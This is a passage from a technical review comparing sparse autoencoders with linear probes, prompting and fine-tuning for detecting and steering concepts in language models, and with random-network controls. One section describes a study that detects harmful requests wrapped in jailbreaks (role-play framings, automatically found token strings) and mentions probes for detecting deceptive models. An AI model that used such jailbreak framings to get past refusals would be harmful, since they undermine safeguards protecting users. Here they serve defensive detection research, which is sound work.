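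On CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or not, one latent fired on ungrammatical text and conflicted with some of the labels. Those labels were often wrong. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of 1,000 labels, whereas native speakers had disagreed with 13% when the dataset's creators checked it. The logistic regression probe also revealed mislabeled sentences.

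The SAE kept an advantage on the mislabeled sentences, though. There, the single latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than a probe on 128 latents, which in turn did considerably better than logistic regression. This doesn't show that the latent is more robust to bad labels. All three had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels overall, so the latent must have done worse on sentences whose labels were right. A classifier that follows the original labels loosely will always agree with the corrected labels fairly often on examples selected because their original labels are wrong.

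Inspecting latents also revealed problems in the study's own datasets. One latent reached an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic datasets, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was picking up the length of the text. A few of the 113 tasks can therefore be solved without detecting the concept they are named after. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers explain that a probe has only one direction, so their check with ordinary probes would probably miss a spurious feature that is only the second or third most relevant, while a list of latents might reveal it.

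### DeepMind's study of harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied in depth the practical task of deciding whether a user's request to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B is harmful. They chose this task partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it. They were mainly interested in jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

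The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. Some of the harmful requests carried one of four jailbreaks, such as a role-play set in a television show or a string of tokens found by automated search. The team also created harmless prompts that look harmful by wrapping dangerous requests in innocent instructions, such as counting the words in the text. The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two innocent instructions that had not appeared in training. To make the test harder, the team put the weaker jailbreaks in training where possible.

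The dense probe performed almost perfectly on all of this. The table gives its AUC, followed by the drop in AUC when a linear probe uses the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

| | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | Unfamiliar data and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe, AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
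| Loss with an SAE further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A probe on a single latent could not fit the training set. A sparse probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and passed the test on held-out data of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. The team had predicted the opposite. Further training on chats closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

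The reconstruction results help explain why. A probe on the reconstruction can use every latent's contribution, so a limit on $k$ can't explain its losses. It lost almost nothing on familiar data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data, where it misranked about 49 pairs in 1,000, compared with about 1 for the dense probe. The SAE had discarded information that the dense probe relied on for unfamiliar data, and tests on familiar data would hardly have shown this.

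Smith and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap has a mixture of causes. Even with a perfect SAE, harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent spurious correlations as well as it represents the true signal, so that a sparse probe would not favor the true signal.

Because the baseline scored 0.999, SAEs could at best have tied it. The study could show that SAEs fail on a task where an ordinary probe succeeds, but it could not show an SAE advantage on tasks where probes do poorly. The 113 datasets include some harder tasks, and SAEs had no consistent advantage there either. Smith and colleagues also mention that Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, had found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

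The team announced that it would deprioritize fundamental SAE research, at least for a time. It found its probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify the change. It also cited the 113-dataset study, a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and AxBench, a benchmark on which simpler methods beat SAEs at both steering and detection. The team thought that if SAEs were a real step forward for interpretability, it would have been easier to find tasks where they win. It planned to turn to other questions, such as how two versions of a model differ and how to interpret models trained to deceive. The team would keep SAEs as one of its tools and still encouraged work on their known flaws, but it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

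### Whether the test says anything about SAEs

Marks doubts that even a perfect SAE would produce probes that generalize much better. He argued in the comments that the DeepMind experiments tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false even if SAEs did everything their designers hoped. He considered the negative result valuable, but thought it was evidence about interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help.

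Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that the original hope for SAEs was a complete and crisp decomposition of activations into interpretable concepts, and that such a decomposition should have done better. He also argued that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they have to work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He thought a large gap between the SAE and the probe meant that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model or because the SAE was bad.

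Nanda's argument about usefulness is convincing, and someone who wants to catch harmful requests today should train a linear probe. Marks's argument is stronger on what the result implies for SAEs as descriptions of a model. Smith and colleagues say they have become less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gave one possible reason, which is that a probe limited to a few latents will perform poorly on a task that depends on many basic concepts at once, however good the latents are. Scores rise steadily with $k$ across the 113 datasets, as one would expect if many tasks are like this.

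Two other experiments would test SAEs more directly. Marks would accept one in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe may use. The test in which o1 ranked latents by their descriptions was similar, but used a language model instead of a person. The ranking helped a little on two of the three tasks. A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested the other experiment, which is to predict what the model will do, for example whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. An SAE might learn the model's own version of "harmful", which differs slightly from the dataset's. It would then match the dataset's labels less well than a probe, but it should predict refusals well.

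### How the baseline changes the verdict

SAEBench also includes k-sparse probing, where SAEs score higher than the baseline because the baseline is different. This baseline applies k-sparse probing to raw channels, the individual numbers in the residual stream. It keeps the $k$ channels whose averages differ most between the classes and fits a probe on those. On Gemma-2-2B, it scores about 0.65.

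The same SAE latent can easily beat the best single channel and still lose to a dense probe. In an invented example, suppose a concept raises 36 channels by 0.5 each, and every channel has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best single channel separates the classes with an AUC of only 0.64, while a dense probe that adds up all 36 channels reaches 0.98. An SAE latent whose direction is about 45 degrees from the concept's true direction reaches about 0.93.

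SAEBench compares SAEs with raw channels, while the two studies from 2025 compared them with dense probes. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they support different claims. If SAE latents beat raw channels at the same $k$, the SAE has gathered a concept into fewer numbers than the model's own coordinates do. That suits the purpose of Karvonen and colleagues, who describe sparse probing as a diagnostic and acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. It doesn't show that an SAE is a good detector, because nobody building a detector would restrict it to a few raw channels. Even the diagnostic claim should be made cautiously, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with important parts left random reached comparable accuracy with a single latent.

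### Results from 2026

The 113 datasets have become a standard test, though several papers from 2026 use them mainly to compare dictionaries with each other. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests a method whose dictionaries vary less between training runs and finds that it performs close to the strongest SAEs. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one set of SAEs averages an AUC of 0.791 with a single latent and 0.859 with five, so the score still depends heavily on $k$.

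*Shaped SAEs* (2026) comes closest to replicating the earlier finding. Its new SAEs clearly outperform older ones on SAEBench's probing tasks, but only marginally on the wider set of 113 datasets. The paper describes this as consistent with Kantamneni and colleagues' conclusion that SAE latents offer little advantage in probing.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the most substantial reply to the negative results. It accepts that SAEs fail but denies that linear probes are the answer. It argues that under superposition, a concept can have its own direction even though a linear classifier cannot read it reliably, because other active concepts interfere. The paper estimates that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a linear method needs about 20,000 dimensions to recover them all, and a nonlinear method about 920. A typical model has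 around 4,000. The formulas behind these estimates omit unknown constants, so they are a better guide to how the two requirements scale than to the exact number of dimensions needed. The estimates also apply to recovering every concept, while a single probe needs to recover only one.

The prediction is that a linear probe will fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. On synthetic data, where the true directions are known, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAEs failed on such combinations too. To find out why, they replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of directions separately for each input. This did not fix the failure when FISTA used the directions the SAE had learned. When it used the true directions, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly, which suggests that the SAEs failed mostly because of the directions they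 had learned.

There is less evidence from real activations. With a learned dictionary, the input-by-input search beat a popular kind of SAE on all eight SAEBench probing datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, a far smaller model, it was also the only unsupervised method to beat probes on raw activations. This result suggests that better dictionaries could eventually compete with linear probes, but for models the size of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe is still the baseline to beat.

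## Prompting, fine-tuning and mean differences as the comparison for steering

An SAE that is worse than a linear probe at detecting a concept could still be better at steering a model's output toward it. The Golden Gate latent, which made SAEs famous, was an example of steering. The simple baselines for steering are a prompt that asks for the concept, fine-tuning on examples of it, and the difference-in-means direction. All three scored higher than SAEs on AxBench, the main benchmark for steering.

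### Adding a vector and clamping a latent

The usual way to steer is to pick a direction $w$ and add a multiple of it to each token's activation $h$ at one layer while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The direction can be a difference in means, the weights of a linear probe, or the direction of an SAE latent. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If $\alpha$ is too low, steering has no effect, and if it is too high, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.

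Clamping fixes the value of an SAE latent instead. Run the encoder, replace the latent's value $z_f$ with a target $c$, decode, and add back whatever part of the original activation the SAE failed to reconstruct. All the other latents cancel out, which leaves

$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\,w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the latent's direction. So clamping is addition with a strength that varies by token. Suppose the target is 100. On a token where the latent is off, clamping adds $100\,w_f$, the same as ordinary addition with $\alpha = 100$. On a token where the latent is already at 30, clamping adds only $70\,w_f$. With a target of zero, clamping removes the latent where it is active and leaves every other token alone.

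### Early wins for SAEs

Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, tried to improve on a published steering vector that made GPT-2 XL write angrily. The original vector was the activation on the word "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". They ran the "Anger" activation through an SAE, took the most active latent, and steered with its direction alone. More of the completions contained angry words than with the original vector, for the same increase in the model's loss on ordinary text.

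A vector for weddings gave mixed results. A vector built from latents picked by hand as relevant was much worse than the original. Removing two directions for space characters from the original vector helped more. Both published vectors were differences between single examples, so beating one is weak evidence that an SAE would beat an average over dozens of examples. The comparison also left out prompting.

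Karvonen, Pai and colleagues had a stronger success in 2024, described in their blog post *Sieve*. They used an SAE to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text) in its code. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes the reported performance as Pareto-optimal, meaning no method in the comparison did better on one measure without doing worse on another. Clamping seems well suited to this task because it can leave the rest of the code unchanged. But the result covers only one behaviour, and suppressing a behaviour is a different problem from introducing one.

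### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues compared steering methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on hundreds of concepts. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers from each model. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE latents with machine-written descriptions. A typical concept is "References to rental services and associated equipment". Every concept therefore has a matching latent, at least according to the latent's description, which ought to favour SAEs.

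They built the data for each concept as follows:

1. Sample 500 descriptions for each of the four layers.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini to answer 72 instructions while working the concept into each answer. These are the positive training examples.
3. Let Gemma answer 72 instructions normally. These are the negative examples, which all the concepts share.
4. For the test set, write new examples of both kinds and add "hard negatives", in which a word related to the concept appears in an unrelated sense.

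In the detection track, each method scores about 72 test passages per concept, and the measure is AUC. The steering track has no correct answers to compare with, so it relies on a language model as judge:

1. Draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of user requests.
2. Generate answers of up to 128 tokens at each of 14 steering strengths.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent.
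4. Combine the three ratings into a harmonic mean.
5. Choose the best strength on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

The harmonic mean of ratings $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

and counts as zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. A model that ignores the request and repeats the word "bridge" therefore earns nothing.

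One test instruction asked for an explanation of natural selection, and the target concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model's answer compared nature to a sculptor and scored 1 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. The SAE-steered model wrote "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and then praised the turnout. Its answer scored 1, 1 and 2, or 1.2 overall.

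For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and the prompt goes before the instruction. Three other baselines fine-tune Gemma on the positive examples. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, LoRA trains small matrices added to some of them, and LoReFT learns small edits to the activations without changing the weights.

### The results

The table gives averages over the four layers. For full fine-tuning, the average covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts per layer.

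| Method | Uses the concept's training examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Yes | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
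| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |

An answer with no zero rating scores at least 1, so with an average of 0.165, at most 16.5% of the SAE-steered answers had no zero rating. No answer can score above 2, so at least 44.7% of the prompted answers had no zero rating. The average score for prompting was also higher on the larger model, rising from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B.

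The SAE's steering score depends partly on the steering method. The main results use addition. Clamping scored only 0.088, a drop of nearly half, which is odd because most latents are off on most tokens, and the two methods should do the same thing there. The printed formula for clamping omits the encoder's activation function, possibly as shorthand. If the code omitted it too, clamping would have shifted the activation by the wrong amount even where the latent was off.

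### Labeled examples explain most of the detection gap

The SAE scores 0.695 at detection, 0.247 below difference-in-means, when it uses the latent whose description supplied the concept. When Wu and colleagues instead used the 144 training examples to choose a latent from the same dictionary, the SAE's score rose by 0.222, closing 90% of the gap. The low score is therefore mostly due to the descriptions. Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that Neuronpedia's descriptions are often skewed towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

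Even with the examples, the SAE scores 0.917, barely above the 0.914 for word counts. This track may be too easy for any method with training examples, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. A classifier can do fairly well by learning to tell the two models' text apart. Wu and colleagues say their word-count baseline exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. A latent chosen by its description can't adapt to such biases. The hard negatives reduce this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

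The order of the methods hardly changed when the concept was rare, although sparse latents might be expected to do better in that case. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of passages contained the concept.

### Better detection does not bring better steering

Choosing the latent with labeled examples raised the detection score by 0.222 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. The difference between detection and steering is even clearer for linear probes, which nearly tie for first at detection but score only 0.098 at steering.

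For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, $(s + n,\; n)$, where $s$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated background that varies from token to token. The best probe has weights $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the background and leaves $s$. But the concept changes only the first number. Steering along $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second, which the model may use for something else. Difference-in-means averages out the background and returns roughly $(1, 0)$, which is the right direction for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen give a similar reason for taking a latent's direction from the SAE's decoder, which writes activations, rather than its encoder, which reads them.

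Wu and colleagues tuned the settings of the probe and similar methods for detection, using ten concepts, and then used the same settings for steering, so a probe tuned for steering might have scored higher. This choice of settings can't explain why choosing a latent that detects better failed to help, because that method has no training settings to tune.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains one vector $w$ for both jobs. It detects the concept on a token by computing $\text{ReLU}(h \cdot w)$. During training, it averages the $k$ largest of these values in the text and adds that multiple of $w$ to every activation:

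$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \text{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)\Big)\, w$$

Training adjusts $w$ so that the model with this change assigns high probability to answers that contain the concept. A penalty pushes the detection values outside the top $k$ towards zero. After training, researchers steer by adding $\alpha w$, as with difference-in-means.

ReFT-r1 steers more than twice as well as difference-in-means and detects concepts about as well. The examples it needs cost less than a cent per concept. On Gemma-2-2B, its steering score was fairly close to prompting's, at about 0.57 compared with 0.71, but on the larger model it averaged only about half of prompting's score. Its drawback compared with an SAE is that somebody has to name the concept first.

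### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If latents that detect a concept well often steer badly, the obvious remedy is to choose latents by what they do to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a cheap way to do this without labeled data:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into next-token scores. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the latent should promote.
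2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the latent up strongly.
3. Find the token among those 20 that the model now ranks highest. Its probability, reduced slightly if its rank is low, is the latent's output score, after subtracting the same quantity without steering.

They also defined an input score, which is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among the same 20. Latents seldom scored high on both. A layer 8 latent that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When they amplified it, the model wrote "school" over and over. A layer 22 latent for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

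Arad and colleagues then tested the method on the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
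| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, though, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase over AxBench's figure was already present in that rerun.

The rerun differed from AxBench in several ways that could explain this. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and took instructions from datasets matched to the concept, so a mathematical concept came with maths problems. It also averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, while AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer first. Suppose one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction without the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and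 2. AxBench scores both answers 0, while averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises the score most when answers fail in different ways.

Each concept has one latent, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the SAE's average, while the baselines' scores still cover all 500 concepts. In a separate test on random latents, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of them. The remaining latents don't help someone who wants to steer towards a removed concept. For a fair comparison, the same judge would have to score prompting and ReFT-r1 on the concepts that passed the filter.

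The filter does seem to identify latents that steer better, but ranking latents is still hard. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several methods of choosing the top $k$ latents for a concept and steering with all of them. Steering did not improve consistently as $k$ grew with any of these methods, which suggests that some highly ranked latents contribute nothing or make steering worse.

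### The Stack Exchange rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published the strongest claim for SAE steering, stating in their title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They suspected that the Neuronpedia descriptions were the weak point, so they replaced them with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic, such as "baseball".

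For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and measured how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low value on Arad and colleagues' output score. They kept the 50 best remaining pairs of latent and tag and steered Gemma-2-9B with them. On several forums, the average AxBench score was about the same as the score Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA.

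The comparison with LoRA is uneven. AxBench tests each method on 500 concepts that the method didn't choose, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching pairs of latents and tags. That difference may also explain why choosing latents by detection worked for them and not for Wu and colleagues, who had to find a latent for every concept on the list. The tags are also simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and prompting scored higher on the tags than on those descriptions. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the AxBench paper without rerunning it. They also used layers 17 and 32, where AxBench used 20 and 31. They didn't compute a difference-in-means direction from the tagged posts, which would have been a natural baseline and taken little compute.

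They reran prompting on the same tags and instructions, so the comparison is fair, and prompting won. The gap was mostly closed on the concept rating alone. SAE steering must therefore have scored lower mainly on relevance or fluency, which fits their description of steering as damaging the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen appear to have misread how AxBench sets the steering strength. They write that it uses one value "across all features", and present their choice of a separate strength for each latent as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues state in the AxBench paper that they select the strength for each method "independently for every concept", and they plot how widely the best values vary. They also multiply the chosen factor by the latent's largest recorded activation, so even a single factor would have given each latent a different strength. Separate strengths therefore can't explain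 Jørgensen and Hansen's higher scores, although their tuning was more thorough. They used 15 instructions at a time to choose the strength and 5 to test it, over repeated splits, whereas AxBench used 5 and 5.

Some of their evidence is more convincing than the comparison with LoRA. They tuned the procedure on layer 32 and seven forums, and held out layer 17 and four other forums to test whether it would carry over. They also steered with 100 random Neuronpedia latents and got scores broadly similar to AxBench's, so their setup wasn't simply more generous. The experiment shows that some latents steer well towards the topics they detect, but not that SAEs steer better than the alternatives.

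### Steering results from 2026

Prompting again led in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a benchmark that tests control of personality, sentiment and language features, with each behaviour specified at three levels of detail. On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means fell from 2.76 at the coarsest level to 0.07 at the finest, while RePS, which trains a steering vector directly from data, fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting averaged about 3.0 across the levels, though methods that edit activations could match or beat it at the coarsest level. Difference-in-means may therefore look much better in a test of broad traits than on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow.

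On AxBench's layer 20 concepts, prompting lost its lead in 2025 to HyperSteer, which trains a second network to predict the edit to the activations from the request and a steering instruction. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists HyperSteer's scores as 0.742 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B, narrowly above prompting's 0.731 and 1.075. Heyman and Vandeputte's own method scored higher still. It builds on the observation that a prompt also works by changing activations. They computed this change by running the same answer through the model with and without the steering prompt and subtracting the activations. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering changes them equally at every token.

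Their method learns a separate strength for each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(h \cdot u + b)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the steering direction, and $u$ and $b$ determine how strongly to push each token. The best version steers at every layer and is trained so that the resulting activations match those of the prompted model. It scored 0.871 on the layer 20 concepts for Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on those for Gemma-2-9B. The gains over prompting came from including the concept more fully. On Gemma-2-2B, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

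A simpler version in the same paper adds one fixed vector at one layer, as difference-in-means does, but trains the vector to imitate the prompt. On Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.903, against 0.322 for difference-in-means. A single vector can therefore steer the larger model quite well, and the main problem with difference-in-means is how it finds the vector. On Gemma-2-2B, the trained vector scored only 0.311.

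None of these vectors comes from an SAE, and the training depends on having a prompt that already works. Prompting was often still better for instructions about answer format. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these instructions when prompted and 71.9% with the best activation method. Combining a prompt with the single-layer version of token-by-token steering raised the rate to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, the same combination raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5%, but the coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

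## Random controls and principal components

Researchers use random controls to test whether an SAE's score depends on anything the network learned, or on anything the SAE learned about the network. Comparing the SAE with a probe or a prompt shows only which is the better tool for a task. Researchers also compare SAEs with PCA, which is much simpler but not random.

A high score means something different under each control:

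| What changes | How the control works | What a high score would imply |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Replace the trained weights with random ones, then train and score an SAE as usual | The score doesn't require anything the network learned |
| The labels | Train a probe to predict labels assigned at random | The probe can learn arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents a concept |
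| The learned dictionary | Keep the trained network but fix part of the SAE at random values | The score doesn't require the SAE to learn that part |
| The learning method | Use principal components in place of SAE latents | A large, sparse dictionary adds nothing on this task |

A high score under one of the random controls casts doubt on the test, but a high score for PCA doesn't, because PCA finds real structure in the activations.

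### Saliency maps and control tasks

Random controls became well known in interpretability through work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps at each step. Maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely did. If a map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it can't explain what the network learned. The maps had looked convincing partly because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any classifier.

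Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomized the labels instead. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a network's activations. The network may represent grammar, or the probe may simply have memorized which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared. With a fresh random label for each occurrence, no probe could do better than chance on new text, and the control would reveal nothing. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

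$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In a hypothetical example, a small neural network used as a probe reaches 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on random tags, for a selectivity of 5 points. A linear probe reaches 94% and 70%, for a selectivity of 24 points. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its result is better evidence about the network being probed, because the linear probe is much worse at memorizing words.

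### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the weights control to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training, which the Pythia project had saved;
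- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the vectors that stand for tokens as they enter and leave the model);
- a noise control, with trained weights but a new random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurs.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing, a variant of the automated interpretability score. Llama 3.1 70B writes a description of each latent, then uses it to predict whether the latent fires on the marked tokens in a passage. The score is the AUC of these predictions.

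On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three randomized ones overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Reconstruction scores were also similar, except for loss recovered, which is uninformative for a random network because the network predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE. The networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more than the network saved before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing preserved the overall size of the weights.

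The automated score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. One SAE trained on Pythia-1B was deliberately crude, with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions and four latents active per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than a normal SAE's, but its automated score was about the same.

Looking at which tokens activate a latent did reveal a difference between trained and random networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

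$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, over its strongest examples. Measured in bits, a latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

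In the random networks, the strongest examples for many of the sampled latents shared a single token, such as "trainers", "papers", "small" or "tasks". One latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", though its description referred to people or entities with authority over something. In the trained network, one latent fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, but some others were as simple as the random ones, including a first-layer latent for "Security".

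Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are "insufficient proof for the discovery of complex, learned computations". They say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title emphasizes the metrics, which fits the evidence.

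### What a random network preserves

An SAE can find real structure in a random network, because such a network passes on much of the structure of its input. Suppose, as SAE researchers do, that an input is a sparse combination of concepts:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions, $z$ is a list of strengths that are mostly zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Now multiply the input by a matrix of random weights $W$:

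$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse list $z$ stays the same, so an SAE trained on $Wx$ can in principle recover the same concepts as one trained on $x$.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found signs that these can add sparsity. They passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network, one built from sparse concepts and the other Gaussian noise. Before the data went through the network, an SAE could represent the sparse data with few latents much more easily than the noise. Afterwards, this difference nearly disappeared. Heap and colleagues did not settle whether large random networks mostly preserve structure or mostly create it.

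For text, the simplest structure to preserve is the identity of the current token. A random network still treats "papers" in a consistent way, so the SAE can give it a latent, and a language model can easily describe that latent. The noise control supports this account. There the weights are trained, but the embeddings no longer identify the tokens, and the scores fall to near chance. (Noise is also unlike anything the network met in training, so its learned computations may have broken down too.)

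So the SAE may have described the random network correctly. The result undermines the automated score as evidence of learned concepts, but it is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find such concepts in a trained network. Several researchers made similar arguments in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and that all the latents sampled from random networks in the paper's appendix were single-token. The same commenter cited a latent from earlier work that tracks a token's position in the text, and argued that an SAE would not find it in a random network. Another commenter blamed the evaluation method and offered to "strongly bet" that latents from random networks are much worse on inspection.

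The thread also quotes an earlier version of the control. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on their one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the team could not find a sensible interpretation for these. They concluded that training the model had created structure beyond the distribution of tokens.

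None of these replies justifies the automated score, since papers had reported high averages as a sign that their SAEs worked. A better test would probably score single-token latents separately, because the clearest difference lay in the latents that fire on many tokens. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Heap and colleagues mention a 2024 study of models that play board games, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They caution that board games differ from language, because many concepts in text are rare, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily so.

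### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the trained network and randomized the SAE. If an SAE's score comes from the directions it has learned, then an SAE that cannot learn them should score much lower. They trained three restricted versions:

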